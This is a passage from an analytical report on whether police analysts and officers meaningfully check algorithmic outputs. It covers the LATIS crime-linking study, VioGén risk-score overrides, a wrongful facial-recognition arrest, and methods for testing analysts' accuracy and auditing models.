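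A crime-linking display could mislead people in a similar way. If it shows that distance and property type both support a link, an analyst may count them as two separate reasons even though they overlap.

Written explanations in the car experiment made people's decisions more accurate by getting them to follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. That helps when most of the advice is right. If the AI is 75% accurate and a display persuades people to accept its advice on 20 more cars, 15 of those answers will be right and 5 wrong. The same effect could make crime linking much worse, because most of the flagged links are false. If a display persuaded an analyst to accept 20 more of the 104 flagged crimes without improving their ability to tell true links from false ones, about 19 of the extra links would be false.

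Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. These experiments covered many kinds of task, and trained analysts may be more sceptical, but a police force should not assume that they are.

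### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations can have the opposite effect when they give people a reason to doubt the answer. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. But if both explanations were wrong in the same way, they could mislead people more than either one alone. The same source cites evidence that explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable.

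According to research that Mishra and colleagues review, whether people can check an explanation for themselves is a better predictor of how well they rely on AI than whether they are given an explanation at all. For example, an analyst can easily check "Both burglars lifted out the kitchen window" against two reports, but given "Method of entry contributed 0.31 to the score", the analyst has no independent way to work out what the contribution should be.

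Involving people in the intermediate steps can help too. In one study that the same researchers cite, people gave an opinion on each part of a decision and then discussed conflicts with the system. They relied on its advice more appropriately than people who received a conventional explanation. An analyst might judge the method of entry, the timing and the location separately before seeing the software's assessment of each. This would take more effort, as do other methods that make people think before accepting advice.

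For systems like theirs, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for reliability. A crime-linking tool could adapt this by listing the differences between two crimes first. For the invented burglaries, it might show "one on a Sunday, one on a Tuesday" and "no shoe print from the first house" above the matching panes. It could also warn that distance and property type often match by chance in the same neighbourhood. These changes might encourage analysts to look for reasons to reject a link, but they could also make analysts reject more true links, so a force would need to test them on both true and false links.

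## What did analysts do when they were observed using a crime-linking tool?

Analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency often checked their software's suggestions against other information, but some spent hours on one of the main checks and others spent seconds. In a study published in July 2026, Woodhams and colleagues watched analysts use LATIS, a tool for linking serious sexual offences, and recorded where the analysts looked and what they clicked. The researchers did not report how often the analysts were right.

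### What the analysts saw on the screen

LATIS is for the agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section, which searches the national database for offences that the same person may have committed. Woodhams, who was a crime analyst more than 20 years ago, says in Mykolas Romeris University's *Can artificial intelligence help catch serial criminals?* (2025) that the work has become harder as the databases have grown. The section's analysts helped design the screens, and she hopes the tool will let them get through more cases in less time.

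The analyst starts from an index offence, and LATIS lists the past offences most likely to be linked to it. Each row shows the case's reference number, its probability and the five coloured cells. A stronger colour means that the feature contributed more to the score. Two of the five features are geographical proximity and similarity of method. The screen also has a radar plot, a chart with several spokes around a centre.

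A button opens the behavioural matrix, a grid of recorded behaviours that works independently of the AI's prediction. Analysts can use it to compare one or more of the listed cases with the index offence, much as they did before LATIS.

The matrix can still repeat a mistake in the database. People have to code each crime report, and they do not always agree. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* cites a reliability test of this type of database. Agreement between coders, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.62 on the class of weapon but only 0.19 to 0.34 on the specific implement. If a coder entered scissors as a knife, the matrix and any score based on that entry would be wrong, and the analyst would have to read the original account to find out.

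### How the researchers ran the sessions

Six analysts volunteered for three sessions each, with a different real series for each session. The analyst received an index offence from the series and the tool's top 20 suggestions, and could also use all the usual data sources. Two analysts missed the third session, which left 16 sessions.

The researchers took notes, tracked the analysts' eyes and mouse movements, and gave them questionnaires afterwards. They made sure the analysts did not already know the three series. Each list contained a crime truly linked to the index offence, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this, so the researchers could not give hints.

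Observing analysts as they used the tool was more direct than most earlier research on linking, which had asked analysts to recall old cases or given people mock tasks. *The practice of crime linkage* had called for more research on how computer tools affect the process.

### Where the analysts looked

The analysts looked most often at the reference number, which they needed to find the full case on another screen. This is good evidence that they used the list as a starting point and did not simply read off the probabilities. Woodhams and colleagues write that they had hoped to see exactly this use.

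Geographical proximity and similarity of method came next. The researchers rank these two inconsistently, so they were probably close. Analysts paid less attention to the other three features, which are also less common in published research on linking.

Partway down the list, the analysts stopped looking at the probabilities but continued to look at proximity and method. This suggests that they did not dismiss a crime only because its score was low. Checking the lower rows this way could help them find a true link that the software had ranked, for example, nineteenth.

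Proximity and method also contributed most to the model's scores. The researchers see this overlap as a strength, because the tool shows analysts the information they want. But the overlap makes analysts more likely to share the model's mistakes.

Eye tracking cannot show what an analyst concluded. An analyst may look at a cell for a long time because it is persuasive, suspicious or hard to read. The results also cover only the tool's main display. They include glances at the button that opens the matrix, but not what the analysts read in the matrix or in the full case records, where they probably did most of their checking.

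### How often they opened the matrix

Analysts opened the matrix at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. In 260 of the 279 openings, they selected a single case to compare with the index offence. The researchers conclude that analysts often checked the AI's suggestions and did not let the tool replace their usual methods.

That is a fair description of most sessions, but the analysts differed greatly.

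| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 openings, 6 min | 24 openings, 17 min | 29 openings, 21 min |
| 2 | 19 openings, 8 min | 22 openings, 7 min | 20 openings, 4 min |
| 3 | 29 openings, 78 min | 22 openings, 60 min | 22 openings, 89 min |
| 4 | 4 openings, 47 min | 1 opening, 19 sec | 1 opening, 11 sec |
| 5 | 9 openings, 7 min | 11 openings, 8 min | absent |
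| 6 | 38 openings, 129 min | 18 openings, 72 min | absent |

Analysts 4 and 6 were both experienced enough to do crime-linking work for a national agency, and both had the same 20 suggestions. Analyst 6 had the matrix open for more than two hours in the first session. Analyst 4 opened it once in each of the last two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time.

These times measure how long the window was open, not how long anyone read it. Analyst 6 may have left it open while reading a case on another screen. Analyst 4 may have checked every suggestion in the full records and found the matrix unnecessary, or may have barely checked the suggestions.

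Analyst 2's behaviour is also hard to interpret. This analyst opened the matrix about 20 times in each session, enough to look once at every suggestion, but in the last session looked at it for only 11 seconds at a time. An expert might be able to see in 11 seconds that two offences have nothing in common, but that seems short for deciding that the same man committed both. Analyst 2 may have made that decision outside the matrix, though.

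A police force could therefore require analysts to open the matrix for every suggested link and still not know whether they had checked each link properly.

### Did the analysts check less carefully over time?

The average opening lasted 2.5 minutes in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues explain that the first index offence was more complex, so it took longer to compare. They attribute the further fall in the third session to growing familiarity with the tool, because the second and third offences were about equally complex.

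A less reassuring explanation is that analysts came to trust the tool and checked its suggestions less carefully, the kind of over-reliance that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) warns about. The questionnaire scores rose from each session to the next although the tool had not changed, which could reflect growing skill, growing trust or both.

But the figures for individual analysts do not show a general decline. Analyst 6, who tended to keep the matrix open for a long time, missed the third session, and this alone would have lowered the average. Among the four analysts who attended all three sessions, the average opening lasted 2.2 minutes in the first, 1.2 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Because their average rose between the second and third sessions, familiarity does not explain the further fall the researchers saw between those sessions.

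The earlier fall also came mostly from two people. Total time with the matrix open dropped by 110 minutes between the first and second sessions, and Analysts 4 and 6 account for 103 of those minutes. Four of the six analysts kept the matrix open slightly longer per opening in the second session than in the first.

The easier second case may explain why Analyst 6 went from 129 minutes to 72. This explanation is less convincing for Analyst 4, who went from 47 minutes to 19 seconds while the others continued to use the matrix regularly. To find out whether Analyst 4 stopped checking or checked elsewhere, the researchers would need to know which full cases each analyst opened and whether Analyst 4's decisions became less accurate.

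Three sessions are too few to rule out a decline. Complacency might take months to develop, after an analyst has seen hundreds of lists and found few surprises. The analysts also knew that researchers were watching them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### What the analysts thought of the tool

The analysts rated LATIS highest for being easy to use and learn. Their views on its usefulness were more mixed, especially on whether it made them more productive. The researchers conclude that the tool needs more work before wider use.

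Each written or spoken comment came from only one to three people. One analyst liked seeing the features side by side instead of searching for each separately. Another comment was that the bars made highly probable links "jump out". This saves time when the probabilities are right, but the bars would also draw attention to a false link with a high score.

Some of the requests could improve checking. One analyst wanted to mark entries already considered, to avoid losing track while switching between screens. Three wanted to hide matrix columns showing behaviours of no interest. That would make the matrix easier to read, but an analyst who hid a column too early might miss a behaviour that counted against the link.

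### The error in the radar plot

During the study, participants told the researchers that the data in the radar plot was wrong. A fault in the algorithm that computed the data had caused the problem. Woodhams and colleagues discarded all their results about the plot and disclosed the fault.

The analysts caught a software error that the developers had missed. This is better evidence than a favourable questionnaire answer, because the analysts had no warning that there was anything to find. They must have paid enough attention to the plot to question it, even though they generally liked the tool that produced it.

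The researchers' account is short and does not explain how the participants recognised the error, but several things probably helped. The plot showed information about particular crimes, which the analysts could check against the matrix and the case records. If the plot contradicted a record, they could tell that one of them was wrong without understanding the algorithm. The fault was in the calculation, so it may have affected many crimes and given the analysts repeated chances to notice it.

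A false link gives analysts fewer contradictions to notice, because the records can be accurate and the crimes can really be similar. In that case nothing on the screen conflicts, so analysts could not detect the error with the skill used to expose the radar plot.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that reviewers must notice a sign of trouble before they can act on it, and that a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training can prevent this. The analysts evidently could notice a sign of trouble in the radar plot, but there may be no sign of a false link between two similar crimes until someone finds DNA or a witness.

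It is also unclear how many of the six analysts noticed the error, how soon they noticed it, and whether anyone used the plot to make a decision before then, so a detection rate can't be calculated. The faulty plot may also have affected the analysts' ratings of the tool, since they rated it as a whole.

### Why the study does not show whether review worked

The researchers studied how usable the tool was. They don't report how many analysts found the true link in each list or how many false links each analyst accepted, though they could have counted both because they knew each list contained a true link. An analyst could have compared every suggestion in the matrix and still chosen the wrong crime.

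Accuracy figures from these sessions would have been imprecise anyway. If each list held one true link, the 16 sessions would include only 16 decisions about a true link. If the analysts had accepted 12 of them (75%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93%. The actual uncertainty would be even greater, because the 16 decisions would concern only three different links.

The lists were also unlike much of the section's normal work. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* describes 2,137 offences from the same database, recorded between 2021 and 2025. About 95% had no known link to another offence, so the right decision must often be to reject every suggestion, as in New York. Analysts in the LATIS study never received a list for which that was the right decision.

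The developers report strong results for the software alone. The University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*, a policy paper by members of the project, reports that 95 of the 100 pairs the algorithm ranked highest in a whole dataset were truly linked. But an analyst starts from one index offence, and its best match may rank far below the top 100.

The team tested its neural network for the same database on 1,165 solved offences from 2021 to 2025, where only 68 of the 678,030 possible pairs were linked. The version with the fewest false alarms flagged 97,013 unlinked pairs and 29 of the 68 linked pairs, so about 1 in 3,300 flagged pairs was a true link. LATIS may use a different model, but these results show that a model can help narrow a search and still leave people nearly all the work of rejecting false links.

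The people who built the tool also ran the evaluation. The agency helped fund the study, and the section's managers reviewed the findings. The researchers took sensible precautions, such as having two of them analyse the comments independently, and they reported results unflattering to the tool. Developers also have access to confidential data that outsiders would struggle to get. But these developers chose what to measure, and a police force deciding whether to rely on its analysts' review would want someone else to measure the analysts' accuracy.

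*Computerized crime linkage systems*, a critical review from 2012, identified four assumptions behind such systems, including that analysts can use the data to link crimes accurately. It found no compelling evidence for any of the four. The LATIS study shows that analysts engage with the data, which they must do to link crimes accurately, but it does not show that the links they make are accurate.

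### How to test whether analysts reject false links

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection task, like finding a tumour in a blurred scan. A simple rejection rate combines how well reviewers can tell true from false with how willing they are to say yes, and this approach separates the two.

The usual measure of the first is called d′ ("d-prime"):

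d′ = z(share of true links accepted) − z(share of false links accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who accepts true and false links at the same rate has a d′ of 0. Each invented analyst below reviews a list of 1 true link and 19 false ones.

| Analyst | True links accepted | False links accepted | d′ | False links accepted per list, on average |
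|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 1 | 9.5 |

The balanced and cautious analysts are equally good at telling true links from false ones, but the cautious one requires more evidence before accepting a link. A force might prefer the balanced analyst when looking for possible victims of a serial rapist, and the cautious one when deciding whom to arrest. The trusting analyst finds no more true links than the balanced one and passes on three times as many false ones. Training might help the trusting analyst, while the other two may only need clearer instructions about how much evidence to require.

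For a fair test, the organisers could mix links that DNA has confirmed with high-scoring ones that it has ruled out. They should include some harder series, such as unsolved ones that police have linked by DNA, because solved series may make both the software and the analysts seem more accurate than they are. *Linking serial sexual offences*, which covers 3,364 crimes from five countries, measured the chance that a linked pair looks more alike than an unlinked one. This was 0.86 at its highest, 0.85 when the researchers included one-off offences and unsolved series, and 0.79 in a sample of only unsolved, DNA-linked series.

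About half of the lists should contain no true link, and the analysts should not know which. Some analysts should work without the tool, to show whether it improves on the old method. On some lists, the organisers could secretly raise the score of a false link. If analysts accept that link more often than they do with its original score, the score is influencing them more than the evidence justifies. The organisers could also plant subtler data errors than the one in the radar plot, such as one wrongly recorded weapon.

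With ten analysts and 20 lists each, the test would include about 100 decisions on true links if each non-empty list held one true link. If the analysts accepted 75 of them, the confidence interval would narrow to roughly 65% to 83%, though it would be somewhat wider if several analysts judged the same links. At the pace of the LATIS sessions, each analyst would need 25 to 40 hours. That is a lot of time for a small specialist unit, but it is reasonable for a tool that the developers hope to extend to other countries and crimes.

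The agency could also learn from its daily work with little extra effort. Its analysts already have to write reports explaining why they included or excluded each potentially linked case. If the agency kept the software's score with each report, it could check the decision whenever a later DNA match or conviction showed whether the crimes were linked. Most links are never resolved this way, so the checked cases would not be typical, but over several years they would show whether analysts who spend 11 seconds on a comparison make more mistakes than those who spend four minutes.

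## Do police officers correct algorithmic outputs or defer to them?

Police officers sometimes correct algorithmic outputs and sometimes defer to them. They trust software more when it agrees with them and leave most risk scores unchanged, but they also ignore predictions they do not believe or lack the time to act on. Apart from the LATIS study, hardly any research has observed people reviewing crime links, so most of the evidence comes from other police tools, and not all of it applies equally well to crime linking.

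### Officers trust advice that matches their own judgement

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) tested how Dutch police officers respond to advice they disagree with. The officers read online about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area around each crime. A map showed two places where they could wait for the fleeing offender, and a mock AI system recommended one.

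The researchers had first interviewed other officers to find out which place police would choose from experience. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. The AI recommended either the expected place or the other one, at random. In some cases it also gave a one-sentence reason, such as that robbers often flee by the motorway.

About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one scenario, which gave 294 answers. They rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

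| Average trust in the recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the place officers expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI recommended the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In a study by Selten and colleagues, police officers trusted algorithmic recommendations significantly more when these matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no significant difference to their trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also somewhat more likely to follow it. The study concludes that officers are less prone to automation bias than to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports their existing views.

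However, the gap in trust is only about 0.4 points, and officers rated even the unexpected recommendations nearly 5 out of 7, so the researchers' claim that officers "only trust" advice that confirms their own view is too strong.

The experiment also can't show whether officers catch errors, because neither place on the map was the correct answer. The analysis left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so it doesn't show what officers would have chosen unaided or how often the AI changed their minds.

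If crime analysts behave in the same way, they will reject false links that surprise them more reliably than false links that fit their suspicions. A detective who believes that one man committed a run of burglaries will probably welcome a suggestion that he committed another. The same habit could make analysts miss true links. An analyst who is sure that burglars stay in their own neighbourhood may reject a link to a burglary across town, and the experiment suggests that a short explanation would do little to change that.

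Analysts have an advantage over the Dutch officers, who had only a map and a few lines of text. An analyst can open both crime reports and may find a reason to reconsider the link. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that an explanation should ideally give officers grounds to follow, reject or cross-check the advice, and that whether it helps depends on the person, the task and the organisation. The one-sentence reasons in the Dutch experiment gave officers nothing to cross-check.

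### Spanish officers keep about 95% of risk scores

Spain has the largest body of police decisions about algorithmic scores. Since 2007 most Spanish police forces have used VioGén, an interior ministry system that estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about the attack, the man's history and her circumstances. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, and each level has a fixed set of protection measures. Police had made more than 7.1 million of these assessments by January 2025, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

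Officers can raise VioGén's risk level if they think it is too low. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers keep the software's level in 95% of cases, a figure it took from a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The law scholar Martínez Cristóbal also writes in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) that officers change about 5% of scores, but he takes this figure from Eticas.

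Eticas argues that officers who keep 95% of the scores are treating them as more than a recommendation and letting the system decide. Martínez Cristóbal calls the officers' power to correct the system marginal. Both may be right, but the 95% figure alone does not prove it.

For one thing, officers can only raise the level. If they think it is too high, they have to leave it, and this is recorded as acceptance. A force would likewise record very few rejections if its crime analysts could add links to the software's list but not remove them, even if they thought many of the links were wrong.

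The rate also does not show which scores the officers changed. Suppose that at each of three police stations, the software assesses 2,000 women and puts 100 of them at too low a level, and officers raise 100 scores.

| Invented station | Scores kept | Raised scores that had been too low | Women left at too low a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 50 | 50 |
| C | 95% | 5 | 95 |

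All three stations would report the same acceptance rate, even though the officers at station A corrected every mistake and those at station C did no better than picking 100 files at random. The officers at station C also gave extra protection to 95 women whose scores were already right, which may have left less protection for others.

### Were the scores that officers kept wrong?

Figures that *The New York Times* collected on what later happened to the women give a partial answer. According to the interior ministry, 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at "negligible" risk, and 14% of those at "low" risk, later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 the software had scored the risk as negligible or low.

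The scores still appear to have some connection with danger. According to figures in Eticas' audit, about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest levels. If the scores were unrelated to danger, roughly 87% of the women killed should also have been at those levels, but the share in the review was 56%. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years and a woman's level can change.

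An attack also does not prove that a particular score was wrong. If 14 in 100 women labelled low risk suffer further harm, then 14 attacks among 100 such women are to be expected. Protection given after a high score may also prevent an attack that would have shown the score to be right. To judge the officers' decisions, someone would have to review the 55 cases to establish what each officer knew at the time and whether it justified raising the risk level.

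Crime links are easier to judge afterwards, so a police force has less excuse for reporting only how many suggested links its analysts accept.

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about how well it worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new rules took effect on 30 June 2025 and replaced the lowest level, *no apreciado* ("not detected"), with "low", partly because some women at the old level later suffered attacks, some of them serious.

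The new rules still allow officers to raise a score but not lower it, and officers must base the change on signs that the form does not cover. Without this condition, an officer could count a threat twice by raising the score for something the form had already counted.

### Changes that an override rate misses or misreads

Officers can also influence a score before it appears, because they supply the data. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, cites studies of offender management in Britain and Canada in which staff used their discretion over the data to get scores that matched their own judgement. Some did this to prevent what they saw as racial bias in the assessments.

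Officers using VioGén could do something similar. They may fill in the form as many times as they need to before the case goes to court, so that they can replace "don't know" answers as more information comes in, and only the last version counts. But an officer who thinks the first result looks wrong could also change a doubtful answer, and the final score would then count as accepted. Crime analysts could do much the same by changing how they code an offence or by adjusting a filter until a crime they doubt drops off the list.

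Some overrides make matters worse. In September 2020, a Spanish court ruled against the interior ministry because the Civil Guard had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband and asked for a protection order. VioGén had rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not detected" without making further enquiries, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023). The rules that Eticas describes do not allow officers to lower a score, so these officers either worked under earlier rules or broke the rules. Anyone who counts overrides as signs of independent human judgement would have to include this one.

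### Angela Lipps and the facial-recognition match

Facial recognition shows what can happen when officers accept a wrong output that they could have checked. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) recounts a recent case reported by *The New York Times* and CNN.

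On 14 July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. A facial-recognition program had identified her. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

The program's manufacturer told reporters that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required", a rule that should have prevented this. Vagle writes that it is unclear how much corroboration took place between the search and the warrant. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools, and their chief said the department had since changed its AI policies.

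Before the arrest, a partner agency used the software to produce the match, the West Fargo police relied on it, and prosecutors brought charges. Each may have assumed that someone earlier had checked it. A suggested crime link can go through a similar series of approvals, and having more people approve it does little to catch errors if none of them looks for new evidence.

The kind of check officers make also matters. The natural way to check a facial match is to compare the two pictures, but this repeats the software's work. Suppose that 1 person in 10 million looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful officer. A collection of 200 million people would contain about 20 such lookalikes. The officer would approve whichever of them the software returned, and at least 19 of the 20 would be innocent. Finding out where each person was on the day of the crime would clear most of them. Lipps's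 whereabouts could be established, and Vagle believes an investigation before the arrest would readily have done so.

Vagle cites news reports of other wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches, in New York and Orlando, and a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation into police who ignored standards after such matches. These cases show that a rule requiring corroboration can fail, but not how often, because when an officer looks into a match and drops it, there is no wrongful arrest for a newspaper to report.

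A false crime link can do the same harm when one of the two offences already has a suspect. Here too, an officer should first check for evidence of where the suspect was on the day of the second burglary, before anyone questions him about it.

### What officers know that the software does not

Marciniak's research is some of the best evidence in favour of officers' judgement. In 2018 he interviewed seven people, for about an hour each, in a medium-sized English police force that had scored offenders automatically since 2016. They included two offender managers, a chief inspector and a neighbourhood sergeant.

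The force's software multiplied a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a harm score, such as 100 points for a murder or 40 for a burglary. Officers could see both numbers and open the case files behind them. They filtered the ranked list to their own area, often recognised the names at the top and looked up the ones they did not.

This sometimes exposed a mistake. One woman was on the most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry, which raised her score. Police never charged her, and officers took her off the list after looking at the records behind the score. According to the force's description of the software, it counted only convictions and cases awaiting a court's decision, so her arrest should not have affected her score. The officers corrected one entry, but the same fault could have raised other people's scores.

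Officers also knew about dangers that were not in the data. A detective chief inspector described a woman who received threatening items in the post, then found notices saying she would be killed, and was later stabbed. The software gave little warning because it had no earlier record to count. A neighbourhood sergeant said that regular, low-level offending in the town centre mattered to local people even though it did not score highly.

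Local knowledge that isn't in the crime reports could be just as useful in crime linking. Suppose the software links a new burglary to one that police have already solved. An analyst who knows that the convicted burglar was in prison on the day of the new offence can reject the link, unless the burglar had an accomplice. Another analyst might know that a locksmith's van was stolen that month, which would explain why several unconnected burglars had the same tools.

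Risk scores also sometimes led police to correct officers' judgements. In one case, a neighbour reported an incident between two brothers, and the officers who attended did not recognise how serious it was. One brother had a high risk score, and a colleague looked into why. That brother's history suggested he might stab the other, and the police put stronger safeguards in place, which they would not have done if the colleague had trusted the first officers' impression.

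These accounts show that officers can correct errors, but not how often they do. Marciniak chose his interviewees from a list of "power users" (early adopters or especially active users of the software), and a manager introduced them to him. He did not watch them make decisions. People who describe their own work cannot report errors they never noticed, and they are more likely to remember errors they caught than errors they let through.

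Other police staff have argued for experienced reviewers. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, report on a British workshop in November 2025 about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants worried about over-reliance and said that police work depends on intuition and a familiarity with local patterns that a model cannot reproduce. One said that the human in the loop "can't just be any human". The researchers recommend that forces put highly experienced officers in charge of such systems first.

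This advice is in some tension with the Dutch experiment, because experience gives officers hunches as well as facts. A colleague can verify a fact such as "he was in prison that week", but a hunch such as "this feels like his work" may be sound or may be the prior belief that makes a false link look convincing. A force that wants to use its officers' knowledge could ask them to write down the fact they are relying on, so that someone else can check it.

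Adding an officer's judgement to the software's output does not guarantee a better result. The retired Dutch officers who chose patrol areas did no better than the AI that advised them.

### Workload, blame and ignored warnings

The sceptics' best argument is that officers defer for practical reasons, which remain even when officers mean well. Vagle calls relying on AI instead of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". In his account of the Lipps case, a computer's quick answer replaced slow and expensive police work. Martínez Cristóbal similarly blames the way public bodies organise work more than the individual officer.

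Time pressure is one reason officers defer to algorithmic scores. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Martínez Cristóbal adds that officers who disagree with VioGén have to write additional reports explaining why, so even an officer with doubts may decide that a small change is not worth the paperwork.

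Fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to the software. Martínez Cristóbal argues that an official who wrongly overrules it will face the consequences alone, whereas one who follows it can blame any mistake on the procedure. His argument is plausible, but he bases it on legal and academic writing and did not interview officers. He also imagines an officer who lowers a violent man's risk level shortly before another attack, although he notes elsewhere that VioGén's rules do not allow officers to lower the risk level.

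A chief inspector told Marciniak of the same fear, that something terrible would happen after the software had given a warning, and someone would ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Officers in the chief inspector's force could set aside a high score, but they felt they had to look at it and be able to justify their decision.

This pressure gives officers a reason to act on a high score but no comparable reason to question a low one. In crime linking, an analyst who rejects a high-scoring link may have to explain the decision if the link proves true, while one who accepts a false link can cite the software's score. The pressure is useful if it makes analysts read each suggestion properly, but it may also lead them to mark doubtful links as "possible" to protect themselves.

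Yet a heavy workload can also make officers disregard the software. The chief inspector found new names at the top of the list every few weeks, although helping or monitoring one person could take three to six months. He had no policy for choosing between them, so he relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two", though the others might have been just as dangerous. If a crime-linking program flagged thousands of pairs, analysts would also have to choose a few and leave most of them unexamined.

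Officers also disregard predictions that they cannot defend to others. In one study that Marciniak cites, police intelligence analysts largely abandoned automated predictions of where crime would happen because their managers wanted to know why an area needed attention, and the predictions came without reasons. In other studies he cites, patrol officers resisted such predictions because they doubted that the software worked or was appropriate. Whether ignoring the predictions did any harm depends on how good they were.

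Police forces can change some of these conditions. If analysts have to give a reason for rejecting a link but can accept one with a click, accepting is easier. A force could ask for one written sentence naming the evidence for either decision. It could also have a colleague who has not been told the first analyst's decision re-examine a random sample of accepted and rejected links. Analysts would then have less reason to think agreeing with the software was the safe choice, and the force would begin to learn which of their decisions were wrong.

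## Can the police check the model itself?

Police can check a model if they run it on many cases with known answers, examine the data it learned from and read its code. Reviewing its results one at a time is not enough. British forces have done these checks unevenly. In the West Midlands, technical work on a model of serious violence exposed a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was. In Bristol, council staff stopped trusting two models, and outside reviewers could not test them because nobody could find the source code.

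### What a review of single links leaves out

| What someone checks | Question it answers | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested link | Did the same person commit these two crimes? | The two reports and independent evidence |
| Error rates | How often is the software wrong, and about whom? | Many results with known answers |
| Training data | Did the model learn from the right examples? | The examples and the rules for choosing them |
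| Code | Does the program do what its makers intended? | The source code and a record of changes |

Suppose an analyst reviews 200 suggested links a year, and DNA or a confession later settles ten of them. If seven of the ten are false, the software's real share of false links could be from about 35% to 93%, so the analyst can't tell a fairly good program from a very bad one. If 20 analysts pooled their results and 140 of 200 settled links were false, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%. But someone has to collect those results, and the settled links may be easier cases than the rest.

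A skew against one district is even harder to notice. Suppose 60% of suggested links are false in the north of a city and 80% in the south, because officers in the south write shorter reports and more of their burglaries look alike on file. An analyst in the south sees many plausible pairs and has no northern list to compare them with. Among ten settled links from each district, about six in the north and eight in the south would be false, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 200 from each, the counts would be about 120 and 160, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A skew against an ethnic group can stay hidden in the same way.

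### Why forces find it hard to test models

Some developers and police forces keep the software secret. Mastrobuoni could not examine the part of KeyCrime that predicted robbers' behaviour, and Gatti found that developers were unresponsive and police agencies argued for secrecy. Companies have a fair reason to hide their code from competitors, and police may not want burglars to know which habits give them away, but neither reason justifies hiding error rates. A developer could let outsiders test the software on solved crimes and count its mistakes without showing them the code.

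The New York developers were more open, and anyone can read how they built and tested Patternizr. But an outsider would need the crime reports, scores and suspect records to repeat the test behind their claim that the software treats racial groups fairly. The outsider would also need to redesign the test, because it did not count false links separately for each group.

Few forces have many people who could check a model. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, quote Elle Pearson, a researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the models in Avon and Somerset. She found that in some instances one person might be creating risk models that affected hundreds of thousands of people. If that person leaves, the force may have no one who understands the model.

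Crime also changes. If window makers fix the weakness that lets burglars lift out a pane, a model trained on old burglaries will keep giving weight to a clue that no longer appears. Police could detect this by testing the model on newer crimes, but only if they had solved enough of them.

### A test on 61 solved romance frauds

The romance-fraud study by Judd and colleagues shows how little a test can establish when the offender is known in few cases. The researchers had 361 frauds, but a court had convicted someone, or the authorities were highly certain of the offender, in only 61. Those 61 cases involved 17 suspects and formed 1,830 pairs, about 4.86% of which had the same offender. The frauds had begun online, and the reports often lacked the suspect's location or accurate dates, so the models could not use the clues that worked best for Porter's burglaries.

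The researchers trained twelve models on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the other 366, 18 of which were linked. The standard method in crime linking is logistic regression, which weights each kind of similarity and adds up the results. Elastic net is a version that shrinks the less useful weights. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

They chose a support vector machine and added two steps to prepare the training data. The first relabelled a linked pair as unlinked if the pair most similar to it was unlinked, on the theory that such a pair was misleading noise. The second generated artificial examples, which raised the share of linked pairs in the training data to 29%.

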